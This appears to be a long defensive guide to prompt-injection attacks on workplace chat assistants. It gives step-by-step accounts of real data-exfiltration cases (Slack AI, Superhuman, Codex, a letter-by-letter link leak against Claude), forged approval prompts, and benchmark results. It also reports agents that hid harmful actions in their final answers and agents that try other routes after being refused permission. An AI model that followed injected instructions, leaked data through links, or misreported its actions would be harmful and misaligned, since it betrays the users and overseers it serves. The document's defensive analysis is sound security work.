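| Salesforce Agentforce | An expired domain | By registering the domain |
| Superhuman Mail | Google Docs | Through a Google form at the same domain |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own service for developers | By having the agent upload files with the attacker's key, so that they went to the attacker's account |
| Antigravity | A public service that logs web requests | By creating a log there and reading it |
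| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Teams and, in the later flaw, Bing | Through an address that passed requests on to any other server |

In most of these cases the vendor still trusted the right company but overlooked that strangers could read data sent to that company's servers, or have the servers forward it. An owner who adds a domain to a list should therefore check who can see the data sent there. A company's own documentation site is usually acceptable, but a service where anyone can open an account, create a form or upload a file is not.

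Many respectable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, and OpenAI warns that a check on the domain at the start of a link can miss where it leads. In work on Notion's assistant, PromptArmor warned that the server that stores copies of images could also be used to redirect requests. Anthropic adds that letters from other alphabets can make a false domain look like an approved one. Software can check every step of a redirect and reject unusual characters, but it can't detect a relay like the one in Teams, where the trusted server makes the second request itself.

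PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes another attack that used the Google Forms method. An injected email made OpenAI's Codex send the contents of a user's other emails to an attacker's form through an image. PromptArmor reported this on 21 April 2026, three months after the Superhuman case became public, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

### OpenAI's check for publicly known addresses

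OpenAI had published a stricter rule by then. In January 2026, it explained that before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or image, software compares the full address with an index of public web pages. A separate program builds the index by visiting public pages, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.

If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation. An address with Alice's medical results at the end will almost never be in the index, because it did not exist until the model wrote it. The check would reject it even at a well-known domain, which an allowlist can't do.

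The rule would have blocked the address in the Codex attack, since no public index would list the address of a form filled in with somebody's private emails. Codex loaded the image anyway, so OpenAI presumably had not yet applied the check to images in Codex's answers.

A drawback for workplaces is that a public index leaves out the addresses of internal tickets, private documents and new code changes, which make up many of the links that colleagues share. Treating all of these as unverified would produce constant warnings, and OpenAI worries that people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. To avoid this, a company would have to add its internal addresses to the index.

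In principle, an attacker could also steal private data using only addresses that are already public. The attacker could publish 26 pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, and wait for the index to record them. An injection could then tell the agent to open the page for the first letter of a password. The address itself contains no private data, but the attacker learns the letter from which page the agent opens. OpenAI claims only that a known public address is much less likely to contain private data, which is fair. Anthropic has had to deal with a working version of this attack.

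### Anthropic's rule against addresses built by the model

Anthropic's tool for opening web pages instead lets Claude open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, the result of a tool that the developer runs, or an earlier search or page. If Claude added private text to an address, the tool would not load it because the altered address would be new. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters.

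When Anthropic introduced the tool in September 2025, Willison welcomed the ban on constructed addresses but objected to the list of permitted sources. Many applications paste untrusted text into what Anthropic's interface calls a user message. Slack's teaching samples do roughly this when they put a whole channel into one prompt. If an outsider posted an address in the channel, it would then count as supplied by the user.

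Claude still could not add data to that address, but in July 2026 Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul got data out without changing any address. At the time, Claude could also open links on pages it had fetched. Paul built a site that appeared to require AI assistants to identify their user by finding a profile. The first page had a link for each letter, and each link led to another page with a link for each letter. Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links, and Paul's server recorded each one it opened. He showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the site would have seen something else.

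Each request in such an attack reveals only a little, but if every page has *k* links and the assistant follows *n* of them in turn, the attacker can distinguish up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> different answers. With 26 links per page, five requests cover nearly 12 million possibilities, enough to spell any five-letter word. This is slower than the Superhuman attack, and stealing a whole document would take thousands of requests, but an attacker could learn a name, an employer or a short password.

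Anthropic closed the route by stopping Claude from following links in pages it has fetched. According to Willison, Anthropic didn't pay Paul a reward because it said it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes Claude less useful for research, where the best source is often one link away from a page that a search returns.

Developers who use the tool in their own assistant can also limit the number of pages Claude opens for one request, which limits the number of letters an attacker could collect. Anthropic's documentation gave no default limit when it described the tool for Claude Opus 4.6. A more recent version adds an option to refuse addresses that appear only in results from the developer's own tools. This is useful for a chat assistant whose tools fetch messages and tickets, because an outsider's links usually arrive that way. It does not help if the program pastes those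 messages into the user's request.

### Checking links before the assistant posts them

OpenAI's check and Anthropic's rule apply only to addresses that each company's own software is about to load. When an assistant posts a link in Slack, Slack loads it, so neither applies. The owner's program has to make the comparison before it sends the message.

The invented company's assistant mostly needs to post links to code changes it has just opened. The code host returns each change's address when it confirms the request. The program can store that address and let the assistant post it only if the model has left it unaltered. The company can also approve the exact addresses of a few internal guides. Allowing the code host's whole domain would be easier, but strangers can create pages there too.

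Suppose a customer writes a support ticket that tells the assistant to search the public channels for a supplier's prices and add them to the web address of a "status image". An employee asks for a summary of the ticket, and the model follows those instructions. The program finds a web address in the draft that neither the code host nor the company supplied, removes it, and posts the rest of the summary. The program must check every part of the draft, including attachments, buttons and image fields.

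An address that appears in the ticket should not count as approved, even if the model copies it exactly. The customer might have included a list of links and told the assistant to choose one based on what it found, as Paul's site did. The program can recognise these links only if it has recorded which text came from the ticket.

The drawback is that the assistant can no longer recommend a useful web page it found through a search. The company could relax the rule for messages that contain nothing from a private source, or let the assistant name the page and leave the employee to look it up. If previews are off, the company could also let the assistant post the link and accept the smaller risk that someone clicks on it.

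## Assistant messages that lead a person to act

A person who acts on an assistant's message can become the confused deputy, carrying out the privileged action for an attacker. The attacker chooses the words, the assistant posts them under its own name, and a reader clicks a link, approves a request or runs a command.

In the invented deployment, a support ticket might lead the assistant to recommend a command that supposedly clears a fault. If an employee copies the command into a terminal, it runs with the employee's permissions. The program's checks on tool calls don't help, since the assistant has only posted a message.

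Most people are wary of an unexpected email, but they may trust an assistant's answer because they asked for it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift among users from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?". In the study, 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an assistant that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. Some of the evidence was hard to see, such as a hidden note in a résumé, so people might notice a plainly odd message more often. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, so a channel full of engineers is not necessarily safer.

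### The Slack AI case of August 2024

PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Slack AI in August 2024. Slack AI answered questions by searching the messages that the person asking could read, including those in public channels they had never joined. The demonstration went as follows:

1. A developer saves an API key, a secret that gives software access to a service, in a private channel with no other members.
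2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel, stays its only member and posts an instruction there. The post names the service, so that a search for the key will find it.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both messages, and Slack AI gives them to the model together.
4. The model follows the attacker's instruction. The developer sees an error message and a link to "reauthenticate", which leads to the attacker's website and has the key in its address.
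5. The developer clicks the link, and the attacker reads the key in the website's log.

The attacker didn't need to know the key or have access to the private channel. They only had to guess what someone would ask, because they had written the post to make the model insert whatever key it found. Colleagues would see the public channel only if they searched for it, so they were unlikely to notice it.

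Slack AI cited sources for its answers, but this answer cited only the developer's private channel. The attacker's post was also missing from the first page of search results. A developer who checked the citation would have found their own message, which might have made the false error more convincing.

In a second demonstration, a user asked for a summary of one person's messages and got a similar link to the attacker's site, but without a secret in it. That answer did cite the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations depended partly on chance. Neither demonstration tested PromptArmor's prediction about uploaded files.

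PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack asked for more information on the 15th and asked another question on the 16th. PromptArmor answered both times, sent more videos and screenshots, and said it intended to publish. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that the information requested in one video was in a public channel, which any member could search, and called this "intended behavior".

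PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The statement doesn't explain what the patch changed.

Slack was right that its access checks had worked. The developer could read their own private message and any public message, and the attacker never opened the private channel. If Slack had shown both messages as ordinary search results, the developer would have seen the key and a strange post from someone they didn't know, and nothing would have leaked.

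The leak became possible when the stranger's post determined what the model did with the key. Checking access to each message can't prevent this, because it establishes only whether the reader may see that message, not whether its author may influence how another message is used. PromptArmor therefore had the better argument that data had crossed a boundary, even though no access check had failed.

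Slack later described the circumstances as limited, which is partly fair, since the attacker needed an account and a user had to ask a matching question and then click a link. But an attacker could post instructions for many likely questions and wait. Willison made a similar point on the day of publication, when he called the API key only an example. He also thought Slack's reply of 19 August showed that the company did not yet understand the problem.

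### Formatting that makes a false message convincing

The link in the Slack AI answer was convincing partly because its label hid its address. In Markdown and similar notations, the writer chooses the visible words and the address separately. The developer could have seen the address by hovering over the link with a mouse, but this isn't possible on a phone. A program can show the domain beside every label, but this makes messages a little harder to read and won't help a reader who mistakes a lookalike domain for the company's own.

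The error message was believable because software fails and logins expire. Some assistants also send real requests to log in or connect an account, so employees learn to expect them. An owner can have the program send these requests in a form that the model can't produce, such as a private notice with a button. Employees can then learn to treat any login link in an ordinary reply as fake. The program can also strip headings, warning symbols and boxes from replies, so the model's text doesn't look like a notice from the chat service.

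A bot's badge correctly shows that software posted the message, but readers may take it to mean that the company vouches for the content. A line such as "Uses support ticket 3127, written by someone outside the company" would be more useful. The program should add this line from its own record of what the model read, because the assistant's own citation can omit the source that matters, as it did in Slack AI.

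### Approval prompts that an attacker can shape

Many assistants ask a person to approve a risky action before carrying it out. But in CurXecute, the command ran before the developer could answer, and Copilot Cowork messaged its own user without asking. Even when an assistant asks in time, an attacker may influence the wording of the approval request, so the person can still approve the wrong thing.

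*Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, from the software security company Checkmarx, describes an attack of this kind on Claude Code. The researchers wrote a public GitHub issue and asked Claude Code to deal with it. The issue led Claude to request permission for a command followed by harmless-looking text, long enough to push the command out of view in the terminal. A developer saw what looked like a routine security report and pressed Enter. In the test, the command only opened a calculator.

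Every developer who tried it approved the command. Checkmarx doesn't say how many there were, and it warns that the attack doesn't work on every run.

Checkmarx's later post, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, added that an attacker could also put harmless text before the command, so that someone who scrolled to the top would find nothing alarming. An attacker could also influence the one-line summary that Claude Code shows with a request. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, text in the prompt could change the formatting on screen, but only after the user had answered. If a product applied such formatting earlier, an attacker could hide the real command and show a harmless one instead. Checkmarx expected to see this but had not found a product that allowed it.

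Neither vendor accepted the reports as vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that users are responsible for reading the whole prompt, including scrolling up. Microsoft closed its case on 4 November 2025 without a fix, saying that the attack required several unusual steps from the user and did not work reliably.

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes prompts that didn't name the file that would be edited. Wiz tested six coding assistants with a project file that was really a pointer to another file elsewhere on the developer's computer. In several of them, the prompt or preview named the harmless-looking file while the edit went to the other one. Claude Code had identified the true target in its reasoning, but the prompt didn't include it.

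Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the problem. Anthropic first replied that the problem was outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It later told Wiz that Claude Code had included a warning about such pointers since version 2.1.32, released nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected and doesn't resolve the conflict in its article.

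Anthropic's position is easier to defend in the Checkmarx case than in the Wiz case. A patient developer could have found the command in the Checkmarx prompt, but reading the Wiz prompt would not have revealed which file the assistant was about to change. Even in the Checkmarx case, the safeguard works only if people keep reading carefully, and there is now fair evidence that many don't.

### How often people approve

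Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. They may, but users also reject plans because they would rather do the work another way, which is a less likely reason to refuse a single command.

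Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. They hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran this study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. It is consistent with the idea that people tire of prompts, but doesn't show the same person becoming less careful.

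Other studies found lower but still worrying rates of unsafe approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on ordinary prompts approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions the prompts showed them (40.3%). These rates depend heavily on the task and on how many of the requests are bad, so they can't be used to predict what would happen in a particular company.

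People also find ways to stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so a product shouldn't treat them as a sign of growing trust.

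The invented company also relies on a colleague to review each code change that the assistant proposes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. Some of those who approved more may have had good reason, if the agents' code improved, but the analysis of how much reviewers commented pointed more towards habit. The colleague's review is still worth having, but the company shouldn't count on it to reveal that the assistant followed an instruction in an untrusted message.

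### What an approval prompt needs to show

A person approving an agent's action needs a description that the attacker can't write. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker and leaves only that copy out of its description when it asks for approval. They showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when software had built the approval prompt from the actual email, with both recipients in the title. No people took part, so this shows only that the second prompt contained the missing information, not that a busy employee would notice it.

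Software can also misdescribe an action if it relies on the wrong source. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page whose "Save draft" button sends a money transfer. A prompt based on the button's label asks the user to approve saving a draft, while one based on the form's contents shows the payee and the amount.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, traces the rule to digital signatures, where the signer must see exactly what they sign. The software that shows the action must also make sure that only this action runs. If the model changes a recipient after the approval, the program has to request approval again. An approval should also expire and work only once. Kodathala and colleagues tested approval mechanisms in software for building agents and could measure in eight of them whether an action could be changed after a person had approved it. Four of the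 eight allowed such changes.

Building such a prompt is difficult for an agent that can run any command. Weng's prototype marked 87% of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect, which would produce far too many prompts. It is much easier for a chat assistant with five fixed tools, because each tool takes a few known values, so the program can write a clear sentence for each tool.

Even the exact values may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the approver has to know what went into the file to notice the problem.

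Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
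| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer harmful requests when they had more information. The benefit of the combined statement over the log is less certain, since the adjusted difference could plausibly have been zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than an employee would normally see, so real approvers might well be less alert.

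The program must also send the prompt to someone authorized to take the action. Kodathala and colleagues point out that anyone in a channel can answer a "reply yes to continue" message. They cite a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the non-owner who had requested the reset. The program should therefore accept an answer only from the account of a named approver.

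An approval prompt is harder to judge when the approver isn't the requester. The requester knows what they asked for and may notice that the assistant is doing something else, while the approver has the right to decide but may know nothing about the task. Quoting the original request in the prompt lets the approver compare it with what the assistant is about to do.

#### A bad and a good prompt

Suppose the invented company lets employees obtain customer records through the assistant if the manager responsible for customer data approves. An employee asks for a summary of a support ticket. The ticket contains an instruction to look up other customers and post their details in the channel, and the model follows it. A bad prompt, written by the model and posted in the channel, might read:

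> To finish the summary, I need to check a few order details and share them with the team. Reply "yes" to continue.

It sounds reasonable, and any employee or supplier guest could answer it. A good prompt would go privately to the manager, and the program would fill in every line:

| Item | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Look up customer records and post them in the order-faults channel |
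| Data | Names, home addresses and phone numbers of 212 customers |
| Who will be able to read it | 34 employees and 6 guests from the supplier |
| Original request | "Summarise ticket 3127", from an employee at 14:05 |
| Outside text the model has read | Ticket 3127, written by someone outside the company |
| Choices | Refuse, or approve this action once within 15 minutes |

The manager can see that nobody asked for 212 addresses and that the supplier's staff would receive them. To get the number of customers, the program can run the query and count the results without giving them to the model. The program identifies the ticket by number because the customer chose the title, which could contain a reassuring sentence. It can also leave out the model's explanation. Anthropic likewise withholds Claude's explanations from its automatic check, so that they can't lead to a bad decision.

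The company should send such prompts through a separate app that the assistant can't post with. Otherwise an injection could make the assistant post a fake prompt with a harmful link. Kodathala and colleagues went further by having the approver confirm on a phone, but in their tests this had no measurable benefit over a prompt from trusted software on the agent's own computer.

Prompts like this take time to read, so the company should save them for actions that expose private data or are hard to undo. Searches of public channels can run without one. If a request is never acceptable, such as posting customer addresses where guests can read them, the program can refuse it without asking the manager.

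The program also has to limit repeated requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way when someone denies them permission, and a manager who refuses the first prompt might approve the fifth. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of requests in any of the seven mechanisms where they could measure this, and in five products a single model turn produced 20 requests at once. In the invented deployment, the program could end the task after one refusal and tell the employee why. The employee would then have to start any new attempt.

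## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

An approval prompt matters only after the model has followed an injected instruction and requested the action. Developers put most of their effort into preventing the model from following the instruction, either by training it to ignore such instructions or by screening text with a separate filter. Both methods have improved greatly since 2024, but both rely on judging text, and an attack in a shared channel may be worded just like a colleague's request.

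### Ranking, marking and screening text

AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request second, while text that a tool returns should count only as information. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI tests this order with both direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer, and indirect ones. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

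OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that is rewarded for finding injections that work. OpenAI uses its attacks to train other models to resist them. Training models to resist injections can have side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a different training method, examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model had solved but the hardened model got wrong. Only four involved a reasoning error, while in 20 the hardened model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer.

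Ranking helps in a channel only if the program gives each piece of text the right rank, and a channel has more kinds of author than the model has ranks. If the program pastes a whole thread into the user's request, as Slack's teaching samples roughly do, a stranger's message gets the same rank as the request, and a model that obeys it is behaving as trained. If the program passes the thread as a tool result, the stranger's message ranks low, but so does a colleague's correction that the requester would want the assistant to follow.

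Some defenses add markers or text to the prompt to keep the model from following injected instructions. Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that request. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests a simpler method, called Reminder, which puts a sentence before every tool result telling the model not to follow instructions in that result. Claude Tag's notice about fetched channel history works in much the same way.

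Markers can give more detail than a rank, such as "guest" or "customer's ticket". But an employee may ask the assistant to do what a supplier suggested earlier in the thread, so the instructions for the task are in text marked as the supplier's. The model then has to work out how much the employee meant to permit. An attacker can also write text that imitates the program's markers, so the program should remove lookalikes or use a random marker that outsiders can't guess.

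Classifiers are separate models that label text as suspicious or harmless. Some screen what the assistant is about to read, and others screen its answer or tool call. They can work well on text that looks odd, such as a false system notice in a customer's address. But "please open a code change that removes the address check" is an ordinary request when it comes from an employee of the invented company and an attack when it appears in a support ticket. A classifier given only the sentence cannot tell which it is. Similarly, Microsoft's filter missed the EchoLeak email because the email's instructions seemed to be addressed to the employee.

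False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose the invented channel receives 500 posts a day, of which one a month is hostile, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The company would get about 150 false alarms for each real attack. Engineers who discuss commands and error messages all day would probably trigger more false alarms than most users.

### AgentDojo's Slack tasks

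*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers the common test they needed to compare these defences properly, and it is still widely used. It simulates four settings in which an agent uses tools, including a Slack workspace.

The Slack setting has 11 tools, which let the agent read and send messages, manage members, and read web pages and files. It has 21 user tasks, such as inviting someone to the workspace using the email address on her website, and 5 attack goals, such as sending a phishing link to a colleague. Pairing every task with every goal gives 105 test cases. The attacker's text goes where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email or a file, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

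After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated workspace to see whether the agent sent the link or invited the outsider. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. The test reports three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds, called the attack success rate.

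Across all four settings in 2024, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and screening the text with a detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

The Slack tasks are hard to protect because the agent needs information from the text it reads. For example, an agent that has to find an email address on a website cannot ignore everything on the site. *AutoDojo* sorts user tasks by how much they leave open and classes none of the 21 Slack tasks as fully specified.

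In newer studies, success rates depend more on the type of attack than on the year. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) used AgentDojo's tools and found that plain injected commands worked at most 0.1% of the time on every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B, where they worked 13.4% of the time. A differently framed attack still made two commercial models, Grok-4.20 and GPT-4.1, request the attacker's tool call for all nine kinds of goal tested. In August 2026, *Will the User Ever Know?* tested four undefended models against an attack designed to go unnoticed. In the Slack setting, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, and in 40% to 90% of cases the agent's final answer also did not mention what it had done.

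That attack worked better in Slack than in AgentDojo's office setting, which has email and calendars. *Will the User Ever Know?* suggests this is because Slack tasks are shorter and more direct, so the agent has fewer chances to ignore the injection. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appear to have no published AgentDojo scores. OpenAI's published injection results for Astra come from other tests, and the company has dropped two of its older tests because recent models get nearly everything right on them.

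### Attacks revised to beat a defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows whether it stops what people have already tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested defences against attackers who knew how each defence worked and kept refining their attacks. Most of the 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks had reported attack success rates near zero, but the refined attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

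Nasr and colleagues used software that repeatedly proposes several versions of an attack, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best versions to write the next ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people did the same thing by hand.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but an automated search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help much against that attack because the agent treats the malicious task as part of the request.

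Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also tested each defence alone, while real products combine several. Someone who posts in a company's channel may not see whether the attack worked, though a guest in the channel can read the replies. An attacker can also often buy the same assistant and practise in a private workspace.

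Commercial products have shown a similar gap. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) recounts that a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic check found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but that Rehberger's targeted attack later worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

### The public competition on indirect prompt injection

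*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

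Each participant saw the conversation so far and knew which action to make the agent take. They could change one piece of outside text, such as a message or a web page, and see the agent's response before trying again. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The organisers built the scenarios themselves, so the results apply more to the models than to finished products with all their filters.

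In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its overall success rate, and the more resistant models did so in about 1% to 3%. These harmful-action rates are more relevant for an assistant that can deploy software, because the damage is done whether or not the assistant mentions it.

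Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, since real attackers usually know less about the conversation. That is reasonable for an attacker of average skill, but an expert who concentrated on one model might do considerably better than the model's average rate. The rates include every failed attempt by beginners, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

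Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Imitating a program's own markers was among the most successful strategies against both the GPT and Claude models, so relying on marks may be risky for owners.

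More capable models were slightly more resistant overall, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance, so an owner can't assume that the model with the best general scores is also the safest in a channel. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest against production agents, which should give better evidence about finished products.

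### Results in the newest system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. Developers now use attacks from the Gray Swan competitions in their system cards, but they don't always use the same ones.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tools and graphical interfaces.

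OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, with safeguards on, for 1,810 attacks from the competitions held in early 2026. The rate for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. In OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests, which use attacks from GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts and Sol resisted 96.23%. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so Astra may be especially good at resisting that attacker.

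Opus 5's 2.0% is hard to compare with Astra's 8.5% because the two cards use different sets of attacks and perhaps different settings. Sol appears in both, at 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Comparisons within each card are more useful, and both cards show a large improvement over the previous model.

Gray Swan has since published its own results for many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. It puts Anthropic's models "close behind" but gives no injection figure for Opus 5.5. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, so the choice of model matters. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers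 can't train on them, as they could with a published set.

| Test | Attack success rate | Attack budget | Did the attacks adapt? | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts | About 272,000 attempts in total | Yes, people saw each response | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | One attempt | Yes, through an automated attacker | Tested off and on |
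| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 15 attempts | No, a fixed set | Not specified |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 15 attempts per scenario | No, a fixed set | On |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own indirect test | 0.21% | Average per attempt | Attacks came from GPT-Red | Not specified |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 15 attacks | Not specified; private test items | Not specified |

The Opus 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat and show how much protection safeguards can add. Anthropic found a similar benefit in its browser extension. An automated attacker that combined known techniques succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A fixed set of attacks, by contrast, may make a new model look safer than it is, because nobody wrote those attacks to get past that model's defences. Developers also receive the competition attacks on their own models and may train on them.

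The setting can matter more than the model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The few results available for group chats, the closest setting to a shared channel, are much worse. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists a 100% attack success rate for five models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6. Across the whole test, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists rates between 10.7% and 29.6% for the same models. Fifteen cases in a second-hand table are weak evidence, and newer models may do better, but a good result in a browser or code editor may not carry over to a channel.

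Companies that sell protection have their own tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims the highest attack success rates against leading models from every provider, and says it is the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate against Carbon contradicts the second claim, unless PromptArmor wrote it before that result appeared. Both companies found attacks that work on one of the most resistant models available.

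### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

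If each injection attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance is still about 33%. In the invented deployment, a stranger could open 200 support tickets with a short script. The stranger might need fewer tickets, because the assistant may reread the same ticket each time a request brings it into the context.

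Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for up to 100 attempts with strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 working in a graphical interface without safeguards. The table compares these and the two Opus results above with the formula's predictions based on the rate for one attempt.

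| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
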